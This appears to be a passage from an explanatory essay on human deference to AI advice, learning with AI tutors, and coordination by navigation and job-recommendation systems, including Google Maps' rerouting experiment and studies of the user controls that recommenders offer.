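Wrong guesses carried no penalty in these two experiments, so in the next three some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the fourth experiment, these participants saw a reminder of the payments before every question. The table below shows that experiment's results, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two columns.

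| | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

The money helped a little. When people with access to the AI could lose money, they consulted it less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3), gave more correct answers and declined to answer slightly more often. Money raised the rate of declining by similar amounts with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken this effect. But AI lowered the rate by much more than money raised it, so people who had both still declined far less often than people who had neither.

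Over six questions, the average person with AI and money at stake would have lost about 36 cents (6 × (0.16 − 0.76) × 10 cents). The average person without AI would have lost about 3 cents. Either would have done better by declining every question. The third experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The average was 30 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake, and 38 and 74 when money was at stake. A person who is 74% sure ought to take a bet that pays 10 cents if she is right and costs 10 cents if she is wrong. So the people with AI bet sensibly given how sure they were, but the AI had made them far too sure.

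Some people with AI must also have given up a correct answer, or one they would have worked out, for the AI's wrong one. Across the groups with no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared next to the question without people asking for it, as summaries now do in search engines. People who saw it declined 1% of the time with no money at stake and 7% of the time with money at stake.

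The participants had no reason to think that this AI was bad at film trivia. Chatbots answer many factual questions well, and the researchers found that several better-known models answered most of these questions correctly. Someone who had learned from such models to trust a fluent answer was applying a reasonable habit in an experiment designed to make it fail. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct. They also didn't record whether the people who rejected the AI's answers had checked them elsewhere.

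### Why deference in an experiment is not a measure of harm

We can't tell from the analyst experiment or the film questions how much harm deference does in ordinary life. The analyst experiment had no wrong answers, and almost all the advice given on the film questions was wrong. Real advice is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so deferring to it brings gains as well as losses.

Suppose Owen, working alone, makes the right decision on 80 claims out of 100, and his agent makes the right decision on 95. If he always defers, he gets 15 more right than he would alone, but he lets through all five of the agent's mistakes. If he could catch three of the five without rejecting any good advice, he would get 98 right. Whether missing those three is a serious harm depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much damage a mistake does, and the experiments fixed both artificially. A mistake about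 the colour of a turtle costs 10 cents, while a mistake about whether someone's house is insured could mean she loses the house.

Making the advice wrong lets the experiments measure how people behave when overruling it would matter. However, neither experiment had a group that got the same advice from a person, which would have helped to interpret the results. Earlier research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues found that people usually give others' advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it. This suggests that AI advice influences people unusually strongly, but those studies used different tasks and advisers.

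The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations has the opposite weakness. It covered real problems, but the researchers seldom saw what happened next. So there is good evidence of strong deference under artificial conditions and of possible harm under natural ones, but very little evidence connecting the two.

### Learning with the answers available

Even if Owen notices the line about claims per policy, he has to know enough statistics to see why it matters. He learned statistics before the agent arrived, but the trainee at the next desk is learning it with the agent open on her screen.

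*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of how using AI during practice affects learning, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, the students practised problems, and then they sat an exam without any help. The classes differed only in what they could use during practice. Some had only their books and notes. Others also had a plain chat window connected to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A third group had a tutor built on the same model, with instructions to give hints but not the answer. Teachers had also given this tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common student mistakes.

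During practice, the students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with books alone, and the students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, which the students took on their own, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had only had books, and the tutor group did about as well as the books group. The tutor had prevented the harm, but its large advantage in practice led to no measurable gain in the exam. The students who had used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, because their good marks in practice had misled them. A clean report might mislead Owen in the same way about how well he understands his agent's methods.

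The trial shows that a carefully prepared tutor is safer than an open chat window, but not which part of the preparation matters. The tutor gave hints rather than answers, and it also had the right solutions, while the plain chatbot got only about half of the problems right. Some of the difference between the two groups could therefore come from students practising on wrong answers.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, who also worked on the analyst experiment, removed that complication in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write correct code for the whole task. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. That gap is about 0.74 standard deviations, which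 means an average member of the AI group would have scored below about 77% of people who had worked without it. The AI group finished a couple of minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. This is unfortunate because someone who supervises an AI's code needs that skill more than the ability to write it. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more partly because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

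Scores among the programmers with the assistant varied with how they used it. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the programmers by their approach. Those who had the assistant write or repair the code mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood, averaged 65% or more, about as well as people without AI. Each group had only two to seven people. The programmers also chose their own approach, so perhaps those who asked for explanations were more curious and would have scored well anyway.

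### Trials where AI tutors helped

Other trials have found that AI can help people learn. In the most striking, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student studied one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in a class where students solved problems together, with the topics swapped for half of them. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and typically in less time. The researchers had written the solutions in advance and told the tutor to take students through them one step at a time. The result is more impressive because the comparison was with good teaching, but the trial covered only two lessons, and the students took the tests soon afterwards.

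In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank evaluated six weeks of after-school sessions in which secondary students used a chatbot with guidance from teachers. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) reports a gain of about 0.31 standard deviations on the final test, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. The comparison group had no after-school sessions, so some of the gain may have come from extra hours with a teacher.

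In a trial in five British secondary schools, run by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, an AI model drafted messages to 165 students who were stuck on mathematics problems, and a tutor checked each message before sending it. The tutors sent about three-quarters of the drafts with little or no change. Students who got this help solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for students whose tutors wrote every message themselves. The researchers called the trial exploratory, and a five-point difference among so few students could easily shrink in a larger trial.

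In the trials that went well, students still had to take the next step themselves, and someone had made sure that the help was accurate and suited to the lesson. Learning suffered where the software could finish the task and nothing stopped students from letting it. This difference helps explain why the results look contradictory. GPT-4, for example, harmed learning in one group of classes in Turkey but not in another.

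Passing an exam without help also doesn't prove that a student can overrule the help. None of these trials was designed to test whether students who had learned from an AI tutor would later notice a bad hint from it. A student who has learned algebra well is more likely to notice, but the mammogram readers were highly skilled and the software still misled them.

### Skills people already have

All of these trials concern skills that people were still learning. Someone like Owen, who was competent before the agent arrived, may lose his skill more slowly or not at all. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in 2025, and some worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to write and check code. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* quotes one who found it increasingly hard to take the time to learn something properly when producing results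 had become so quick. These people are well placed to notice a change in their work, but they reported worries rather than measured losses of skill, and the Turkish students show that people can badly misjudge what they have learned.

Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres started using AI to find growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. If relying on the AI caused the drop, experienced doctors lost some of their skill within months. But the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to use the AI, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time.

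Navigation has a longer record, because people have followed satellite directions for more than twenty years. In *Habitual use of Global Positioning System negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments where they had to find their own way. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory. Three years later the researchers retested 13 of the drivers, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used GPS most since the first test.

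People who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS, which could explain the first result even if GPS does no harm. Dahmani and Bohbot reply that the heavy users didn't seem to have started using GPS because of a poor sense of direction. The retest is better evidence because it followed the same people over time, but it included only 13 of them, and someone whose memory was already getting worse might have turned to GPS for that reason.

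Later research supports a weaker version of the claim. A 2024 review by Laura Miola and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that people who use GPS more tend to know their surroundings less well and to report a poorer sense of direction. Most of that evidence is correlational too. Researchers can more easily show that people learn little about a route while a device is directing them along it, though how much they learn depends on the kind of guidance. Gregory Clemenson and colleagues (2021) compared turn-by-turn directions with a sound that seemed to come from the destination, which let people know which way to head but left them to choose the streets. The people who followed the sound formed a more accurate mental map of the area.

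This is much like the difference between the Turkish tutor and the plain chatbot. Marta's route app gives her every turn, so after a year of driving to the same patients she may know the town less well than she would have otherwise. If she needs to overrule the app, she can still tell that a road is closed, but she may not know another way round.

### What Owen would need

Owen needs to notice when the agent has made a debatable choice, and there is fairly good evidence that people are weak at this. The analysts knew which methods they had used, but they were much worse at judging how far the agent had decided the matter for them, and more experience didn't reliably help. In a long report, Owen would have to find such choices among hundreds of routine ones, which is harder than in the experiment, where there were only a handful.

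A guided person also needs a view of their own to compare with the agent's, and this looks like the most fragile of the abilities that researchers have tested. Most analysts who started with a preference gave it up when the agent argued against it, and people answering film questions gave up answers they would have got right. Changing one's mind after a good argument is usually a virtue, but less so for a person who has heard only one side, since an equally able agent with the opposite instructions would have convinced them of the opposite. This must have been true of many of the analysts, because their choices closely followed the coin toss that decided which side the agent argued.

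The findings on competence depend much more on how people use the software. Students and programmers learned less when the AI did the work for them, and often learned as much or more when it left the next step to them. The colonoscopy study and the research on GPS give Owen a reason to keep practising the skills he already has, but neither is strong enough to show how much he will lose if he doesn't.

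Finally, Owen has to be willing to use what he knows. A loss of 10 cents was enough to make people consult the AI less and get more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues read this as a change in people's willingness to think for themselves, not in their ability. Even with money at stake, though, most people still accepted answers they should have doubted. Employers control much bigger incentives, which can encourage independent judgement or discourage it. If Owen's manager asks him to explain every report on which he disagreed with the agent, but never asks about the ones he signed unchanged, he will soon learn that agreeing is less trouble.

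## Who decides when one person's interest and the group's differ?

Owen needs his own judgement because his agent may be wrong. When Marta overrules her route app, she may be right that another route is faster for her and still slow other drivers down. An app that coordinates drivers must therefore sometimes recommend a route that isn't the best for the person who asked.

### A thousand drivers and two roads

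Suppose 1,000 drivers, including Marta, travel from the same suburb to the same town every morning. Each can choose a long road, which always takes 20 minutes, or a short one, which takes n/50 minutes when n drivers use it, so 10 minutes with 500 drivers and 20 with all 1,000.

Left to choose for themselves, drivers all take the short road, because anyone on the long road would get there at least as fast by switching. Everybody then needs 20 minutes, the same as if the short road did not exist.

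If a coordinator sends 500 drivers down each road, the average trip falls to 15 minutes. Half the drivers save ten minutes, and nobody's trip gets longer. But anyone on the long road could switch and arrive in just over ten minutes (501/50). If they all switched, every trip would take 20 minutes again.

Marta doesn't feel the delay she causes. When she joins 500 others on the short road, each of their journeys takes 1.2 seconds longer. That adds up to 10 minutes, and her own journey takes about 10 more. A coordinator who counts both gets 20 minutes, the same as for the long road, which is why 500 is the best number of drivers for the short road.

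Transport researchers call routes "user-optimal" when each driver takes the best one for herself, and "system-optimal" when the total time or fuel used by all drivers is as low as possible. The two can differ for fuel as well as time. The Center for Transportation Studies' *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance* points out that the fuel-efficient setting in Google Maps minimises each driver's own emissions, which isn't the same as minimising the total from all drivers.

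The two-road example shows the most that coordination can help when delays rise in a straight line with traffic. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that, under this condition, self-interested drivers take at most a third longer on average than they would under the best plan, which is the difference between 20 minutes and 15. Real gains can be much smaller. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes a model of traffic in Rio de Janeiro during the 2016 Olympics, in which drivers who kept to their usual routes took up to 7% longer. Drivers avoided about as much of that delay by taking their own fastest routes as by following a plan for everyone's benefit.

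### Getting people onto the long road

The coordinator could withhold information by showing 500 drivers only the long road. This is easy because nobody has to agree, but it works only until Marta hears that a colleague's journey took ten minutes. She may then distrust the app even when its advice would suit her. The coordinator could also send the same 500 people the long way every day without them finding out.

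Taking turns is fairer. Marta would use the long road every other day and spend 30 minutes driving over two days instead of 40. She would still be tempted to cheat on her long-road days, because it would save her almost ten minutes. If 100 of the 500 drivers assigned to the long road cheated one morning, the short road would take 12 minutes and the average would rise only to 15.2. The scheme can therefore survive some cheating, but it might fail if drivers learned that cheats get to work early.

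Charging drivers to use the short road removes the temptation to switch to it. Suppose the charge is worth ten minutes of a driver's time. With 500 drivers on the short road, each spends ten minutes driving and pays the charge, so nobody gains by switching and the coordinator has no reason to hide anything. But the charge uses up everything those drivers save. If the operator keeps the money, the drivers are no better off than before. If it shares the money equally among all 1,000, each gets five minutes' worth back, and everyone ends up with the equivalent of a 15-minute journey. This assumes that everyone would pay the same amount to save a minute. In practice, a care worker might take the long road every day because she can't afford the charge.

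Lastly, the coordinator could ask for volunteers. If 200 people agreed to take the long road, the short one would take 16 minutes and the average trip would take 16.8. A fifth of the drivers would produce almost two-thirds of the possible saving. Their own trip would still take 20 minutes, but they would know they were helping 800 neighbours reach town earlier.

The coordinator doesn't have to aim for the full saving. If the app counted the delay each driver causes at half its real size, it would put about 667 drivers on the short road, which would then take 13.3 minutes, and the average trip would take 15.6. That achieves nearly nine-tenths of the saving, while the drivers on the long road give up less than seven minutes instead of ten. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González, 2016) modelled the morning rush hour in five cities and found similarly that a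 moderate concern for the common good was enough to save drivers a significant amount of time.

### Google's experiment in ten cities

Google tried a small version of this on real roads, and the journal *Nature Cities* published the results in June 2026. Researchers picked about 100 often-congested stretches of road in each of ten US cities, including Los Angeles, Chicago and Atlanta. For six months they alternated daily between the ordinary Google Maps algorithm and a modified one.

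They applied each version to the whole city at once, alternating by day. If they had instead changed the routes of randomly chosen drivers, the other drivers would also have benefited from the clearer roads, and comparing the two groups would have missed part of the effect. Alternating days largely avoids this problem, although a driver who discovered a new route on Monday might have used it again on Tuesday.

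A route app gives each stretch of road a score, mostly its expected travel time, and looks for the route with the lowest total. On the modified days, Google's researchers raised this score, the "perceived cost", for the congested stretches. Suppose, with invented figures, that the motorway takes 20 minutes and another main road takes 20.5. The app would normally recommend the motorway. With a one-minute penalty, the motorway scores 21, so the app recommends the other road. But if the other road took 23 minutes, the app would still recommend the motorway. The penalty therefore limits how much time the app can add to a driver's trip.

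The penalty in the software works like a toll, with the same arithmetic as the charge on the short road. The rerouted driver loses time, and nobody compensates her for it.

Arora and Kreidieh of Google Research report that speeds on the targeted stretches rose by a median of about 2%. Across all the affected roads, including those that gained traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at the busiest times. The researchers changed the recommended route on fewer than 2% of trips. The effects varied between cities. RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative American site, puts the gains at 4.56% in Los Angeles and 3.3% in Atlanta.

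The rerouted drivers lost about 30 seconds on average compared with the fastest route, according to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026). The average saving for everyone was smaller, at 0.25% of a trip according to RedState, or less than five seconds on a half-hour drive. RedState notes that ordinary journey times vary about 40 times as much from day to day. The researchers estimated that continuing the scheme would save each city over 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which unwire.hk says is about as much as 200 cars emit.

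The effect was small partly by design. One of the researchers, Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that they kept the changes small because making a road much faster attracts more drivers, who fill it up again.

### What drivers and cities knew

Arora and Kreidieh describe the method in some detail but don't mention asking drivers for consent or involving the cities. RedState writes that nobody told drivers which kind of day it was. iPhoned's *Google Maps laat bewust níét de snelste route zien* reports that Google declined to tell the news site SFGate whether local authorities knew about the test. Drivers could ignore the recommended route or use another app, as the researchers stress, but a driver who believes she has been given the fastest route has no reason to look for a faster one.

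How much this matters depends on what people expected. iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden* argues that users don't expect the app to lengthen their journey for other people's benefit. A defender could reply that few drivers would notice an extra 30 seconds, and that drivers who lose time one day gain from other people's detours another day. I-280 drivers in San Francisco might disagree if they never use the highway that the detours relieved.

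But the size of the detour doesn't determine who should have chosen it. Google could raise the penalty from one minute to five without asking anyone, and republican political theorists object to that kind of unchecked power as domination. With more than two billion monthly users, Google Maps also has great performative power, so a small change to its rankings can move a lot of traffic.

Some of that traffic passes the homes of people who don't use the app. In Atlanta, cars moved from the central highway to many other roads, mostly around the edge of the area, and each gained fewer cars than the highway lost. The researchers chose alternative roads of a similar type, which should have kept most motorway traffic off residential streets. Still, average speed across all the affected roads can rise while some of them get slower. Speed is also a poor measure of what residents want, because a street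 that gains a car every two minutes may still flow well but be harder for a child to cross.

Ordinary route advice has already caused this kind of trouble. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* lists several French towns where traffic moved onto secondary roads that weren't built for it, damaging the surface and endangering pedestrians. Los Angeles had to make the steep, narrow Baxter Street one-way after apps turned it into a shortcut. A town that suspects Google's experiment caused similar problems can't easily check, because the company treats its trip and traffic data as confidential. The journal had the findings peer-reviewed, as RedState acknowledges, so the same article goes too far when it says no outside party reviewed them. But reviewers don't normally examine what happened on each street.

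Google handles traffic lights differently: its Project Green Light suggests new timings to city engineers, who can reject them. RedState reports that engineers in Manchester ignored most of the suggestions and that Seattle reversed at least one change because it made things worse. The software hadn't accounted for things like bus routes or a nearby school. These cases also support leaving the final decision to people who know the streets, though the article presents them as a failure. Arora and Kreidieh don't describe a similar review for routes.

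### When most drivers follow an app

Google's experiment changed the advice and kept the number of users the same. Researchers in Italy instead varied the number of users, in a simulation of Florence, Milan and Rome. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) took morning journeys from the GPS records of real cars and asked services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom for routes. They then raised the share of simulated drivers who followed the advice from none to all, in steps of 10%. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to imitate people's imperfect knowledge.

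With few cars on the road, the navigation apps mostly reduced emissions however many drivers used them. In heavy traffic, the benefit grew as more drivers used the apps, but in most cases it levelled off or shrank once 60–80% did. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 40% of drivers followed Google Maps. When everyone followed it, emissions were 2.2% higher than with no app, and when everyone followed Bing Maps, they were 9.1% higher. In Milan, however, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19–22% even when everyone followed them.

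The apps tend to suggest similar routes for similar trips, so as more drivers use them, more cars end up on the same main roads. In Florence, major roads make up a small part of the network, but their share of emissions rose from about 18% when nobody used an app to 36% when everyone did. Drivers without an app spread out more, partly because they made mistakes. A TomTom setting designed to save fuel followed the same pattern, because its routes no longer save fuel when everyone takes them.

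These results help reconcile some earlier ones. Arora, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and found that the app's users saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their emissions. The researchers used traffic data from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the roads were quieter, and expected the savings to grow as congestion returned. The Italian simulations suggest that whether the savings grow depends on how many people use the app. Another simulation, *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024), found that traffic improved when 30–60% of drivers followed live route advice.

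The exact thresholds in the Italian study are uncertain. Cornacchia and colleagues asked the services for routes on future dates, so the advice reflected typical traffic and couldn't respond to a jam as it formed. Live advice might have spread the cars out more. The researchers think they underestimated the problem, because real apps and drivers keep adapting to each other. They also assumed that the services plan each journey separately, but Google has since shown that a service can coordinate at least a few journeys.

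They considered real-road experiments impractical at scale, partly because these would need drivers' explicit consent and cities' cooperation. Google ran one anyway, and it produced evidence that no simulation could. The researchers could still have told the public about it beforehand.

### Sending job seekers to the same vacancies

Job sites can create the same kind of crowding. Suppose ten hospitals each have one opening for a trainee interpreter, and Marta and 19 other people want one. A site that scores each vacancy separately may put the same two jobs at the top of everyone's list because they pay best. If everyone applies only to one of those two, eight openings stay empty. The site could fill all ten by sending two people to each hospital.

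Marta's interest and the group's are closer here than on the road. Her chance of a job rises from one in ten to one in two when the site spreads people out, so she would probably want it to do that. A milder conflict then arises, because if only two other people are applying to the best-paid hospital, she could apply there too and have a one-in-three chance of a better job. Real job seekers also apply to several vacancies, which makes all these differences smaller.

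The early trials tested whether recommendations help the people who get them. For *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (2019), Michèle Belot, Philipp Kircher and Paul Muller invited about 300 unemployed people in Edinburgh to search for jobs on their website once a week for 12 weeks. The site showed half of them other occupations that might suit their experience. This group looked at a wider range of jobs and got more interviews, especially those who had been searching narrowly and had been out of work for a few months. The trial was too small to show reliably whether more of them found jobs. In a later trial with long-term unemployed people in Britain, the same researchers found positive effects on getting stable work, but these were statistically significant only among those who had used the site at least once.

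Thomas Le Barbanchon, Lena Hensvik and Roland Rathelot ran a much larger trial on Sweden's biggest online job board, reported in *How Can AI Improve Search and Matching?* (2023). Their system recommended vacancies based on each person's earlier clicks. Over the following six months, employment was 0.6% higher among people who got recommendations, and recommending a vacancy made a person 5% more likely to end up at that workplace. Both effects are small, but a job board can produce them for very many people at almost no cost.

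Simply comparing guided and unguided people can't show whether anyone else lost out. If Marta gets a job that another applicant would otherwise have got, that counts as a success in the trial, but the number of people in work stays the same. Le Barbanchon and colleagues therefore also randomised which vacancies the site recommended, compared whole markets, and found little crowding.

In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (2022), Steffen Altmann, Anita Glenny and colleagues gave unemployed people in Denmark an online page with suggested occupations and information about vacancies, and varied the share of people who got it from region to region. Where fewer than half got it, recipients' earnings and working hours rose by about 9% over the next year. Where more people got it, they competed for similar vacancies and much of the benefit disappeared. The result closely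 resembles the simulated traffic in Rome, but it comes from real job seekers.

The Swedish recommendations may have caused less crowding because they depended on what each person had clicked on, which would send people to different vacancies. Nobody has tested that explanation by comparing the two systems. But a French trial suggests that recommendations can reduce crowding if they draw people away from fields with too many job seekers. Luc Behaghel, Sofia Dromundo and colleagues worked with the national employment service, about 1.2 million job seekers and 100,000 employers, and published the results as *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (2024). Women encouraged to use the system became about 2% more likely to find work. The researchers estimate that it also helped other people, because some applicants left those crowded fields. The extra competition in other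 fields cancelled only part of this gain.

### What each answer costs

The table shows, for the two roads, what happens to a scheme when people are allowed to refuse it. Figures are average journey times in minutes. Everyone outside the scheme takes the short road.

| Arrangement | People in the scheme | People outside it | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | – | 20 | 20 |
| 200 volunteers always take the long road | 20 | 16 | 16.8 |
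| All 1,000 take turns | 15 | – | 15 |
| 100 opt out, and the rest take more turns | 15.6 | 10 | 15 |
| 500 opt out, and the rest always take the long road | 20 | 10 | 15 |

If the operator needs each driver's consent first, the scheme starts with the drivers who agree, and the time saved depends on how many do. Their answers depend on what the operator asks. If the app asks Marta every morning whether she'll take the long road, she has a reason to refuse every time. If it asks her once whether she'll take turns with everyone else, she can compare 15 minutes with 20 and has a good reason to agree, as long as enough others do too. She could also set conditions, such as never losing more than a minute and never being rerouted when a patient is waiting.

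An opt-out keeps more people in, because everyone takes part unless they object. When 100 drivers leave, the other 900 use the long road slightly more often, which adds about 33 seconds a day to each one's travel time. They still do much better than with no coordination. When 500 leave, those who remain gain nothing from taking part, and the scheme will probably collapse. On Google's scale, where a detour adds 30 seconds, few people might bother to opt out. But people can only choose to opt out if they know the scheme exists.

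Disclosure is therefore part of any form of consent, but it can reduce the benefit to traffic, because a driver who reads "this route is 30 seconds slower and eases the motorway" may take the motorway. The Estonian radio commentator Kristjan Port, in *Google'i eksperiment kasvatas suurlinnades liikluskiirust paar protsenti*, raises the possibility that a slightly better traffic system lasts only if people don't notice it, since visible improvements attract more cars. Google could measure how much of the benefit disclosure removes by labelling the detours on half of the modified days. Publishing the list of penalised roads and the size of the penalty would reduce the benefit much less, because few drivers would look them up before work, but cities and residents' groups could still check them.

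None of this helps someone whose quiet street has become the alternative route. She hasn't installed the app, and the drivers who have can't consent on her behalf. This is the best argument for a public mandate, under which elected authorities decide which roads an operator may relieve and which it must leave alone. A mandate also makes the charge on the short road possible. Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre for about seven months in 2006. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and the city's residents then voted narrowly to keep the charge. Some surrounding towns held their own referendums, and most voters there opposed it, so the outcome of a public decision depends on who gets to vote.

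A mandate also takes time and may produce very little. California considered a bill that, according to Townhall, would have let cities tell navigation companies to keep drivers off certain streets. Carl DeMaio, a Republican in the state assembly, objected that officials might add 30 minutes to people's commutes, but gave no evidence for that figure. The version that became law on 14 September 2026, the California Legislature's *AB 2015* (2026), only requires the state's transport department to study the effects of navigation apps in one area. Companies don't have to change any routes, and the report isn't due until January 2029, according to El Comercio's *California pone en la mira a Google Maps, Waze y otras apps*.

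For small detours between similar main roads, a published limit and an easy opt-out seem enough to protect drivers. Sending more traffic through a neighbourhood should require the city's agreement, even if that makes the scheme slower to start and less efficient.

Steering people's careers calls for stricter limits than steering their routes. Marta can't take turns with others at having a career, and a job site that steered her away from the best-paid hospital to make room for others would have no practical way to make it up to her. Google's researchers used only alternative routes with similar travel times. A job site could likewise ask people which vacancies they rate about equally and spread them among those.

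The site could also tell Marta how many other people are applying, but that may not spread applicants across more jobs. In an experiment with 2.3 million LinkedIn users, the economist Laura Gee found that showing the number of applicants made people 3.5% more likely to finish an application. Perhaps they took a large number of applicants as a sign of a good job. The site might do better to show the number and also suggest a similar vacancy with fewer applicants, while keeping the hospital job on the list so that Marta can still apply for it even though forty people already have.

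## Do the controls offered to users work?

Marta clicks on a cleaning job for a friend, and her job site starts to fill up with cleaning jobs. She can press "not interested", edit her profile, or ignore the list and search for herself. Controls like these are her quickest remedy because she doesn't have to wait for a court or a city council. But they help only if the site does what she asked. Even then, most affect only a single choice or a little of what the system learns, and very few affect its goal.

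### Buttons and settings

When Marta presses a feedback button, she adds one more piece of evidence to the user model, but the operator decides how much weight it gets relative to her other clicks.

In the best-known test of such buttons, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of Mozilla studied 22,722 YouTube users who had installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting videos. Depending on the user's group, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or nothing. The researchers then checked how often YouTube recommended similar videos. Compared with sending nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

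YouTube replied that it doesn't want its controls to filter out whole topics, because that could create echo chambers. This approach suits a viewer who rejects one cooking video but likes the rest. However, when she presses the button, she can't tell whether YouTube will interpret it as rejecting that video, that cook or all cooking videos.

Platforms have added controls, but *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still finds many of them crude. YouTube users can clear their watch history, and TikTok users can turn off some personalisation. The "why you see this" labels on Facebook and TikTok list broad categories but don't show how much each one affected the recommendation.

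Wu and colleagues designed a mock-up of TikTok with finer controls. Sliders set the influence of five kinds of data, including searches, clicks and the interests a person has stated. Another setting determines whether recent or older behaviour counts for more, and a diary links a user's actions to later changes in her recommendations. These controls let users adjust the learning rule, which hardly any existing setting does. On a job site with these controls, Marta could lower the influence of her clicks and raise that of her stated interests, and she should then see fewer cleaning jobs. The 19 people who tried the mock-up said it helped them understand how their actions shaped what they saw. But the sliders weren't connected to a working recommender, so the study couldn't test whether moving them would have the promised effect.

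The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some settings compulsory. Online platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main factors behind their recommendations and why some matter more than others. If a platform offers several versions of its recommender, users must be able to switch between them from the page where the recommendations appear. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version that isn't based on profiling.

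Letting users switch feeds gives them little control if the platform keeps undoing their choice. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram users could choose a feed that wasn't based on profiling, but the apps went back to the profiled feed when users reopened them. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to preserve users' choice.

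Even a switch that works only lets users choose between two of the company's own designs. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues, working with Meta, moved a random group of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which probably few of them wanted. A user who turns off profiling stops the platform from using what it has inferred about her, but she hasn't told it what she would like instead.

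### Profiles that people can edit

Some newer recommenders describe each user in a sentence or a paragraph of ordinary language. The user can read and correct this profile, which she could hardly do with the 40 numbers in Duolingo's model. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such corrections change the recommendations as intended.

Zhou and colleagues had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, write a profile from 50 films that a real person had rated. Then they added a sentence to the profile asking for more or less of something, such as "The user \*does not want\* to see movies where the dog dies." The recommender ranked the same 100 films before and after the edit, and half of those films involved the topic. They did this for 19 genres and 75 content warnings, with ten users each, for a total of 940 tests in each direction.

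Their score is the share of pairs in which a film with the topic ranks above a film without it. With 50 films of each kind, there are 2,500 pairs. A random order scores about 0.5, and a list with every dog-death film at the bottom scores 0. Multiplying a change in the score by 50 gives the number of films without the topic that the average film with the topic has moved past.

| Request | How the system ranks films | Change in score | Average move |
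|---|---|---|---|
| More of a topic | Language model predicts ratings | +0.048 | Up past 2.4 of 50 films |
| Less of a topic | Language model predicts ratings | −0.027 | Down past 1.3 |
| Less of a topic | Similarity between texts | +0.047 | Up past 2.4 |
| Less of a genre | Language model predicts ratings | −0.065 | Down past 3.3 |
| Less of what a content warning covers | Language model predicts ratings | −0.017 | Down past 0.8 |
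| The same, with the topic labelled on each film | Language model predicts ratings | −0.172 | Down past 8.6 |

With the language model, the edits usually had the intended effect, but it was small. Requests for less of a topic succeeded for 76 of the 94 topics. For the dog, the change was 0.001, so a person who wrote that sentence would have seen almost the same list.

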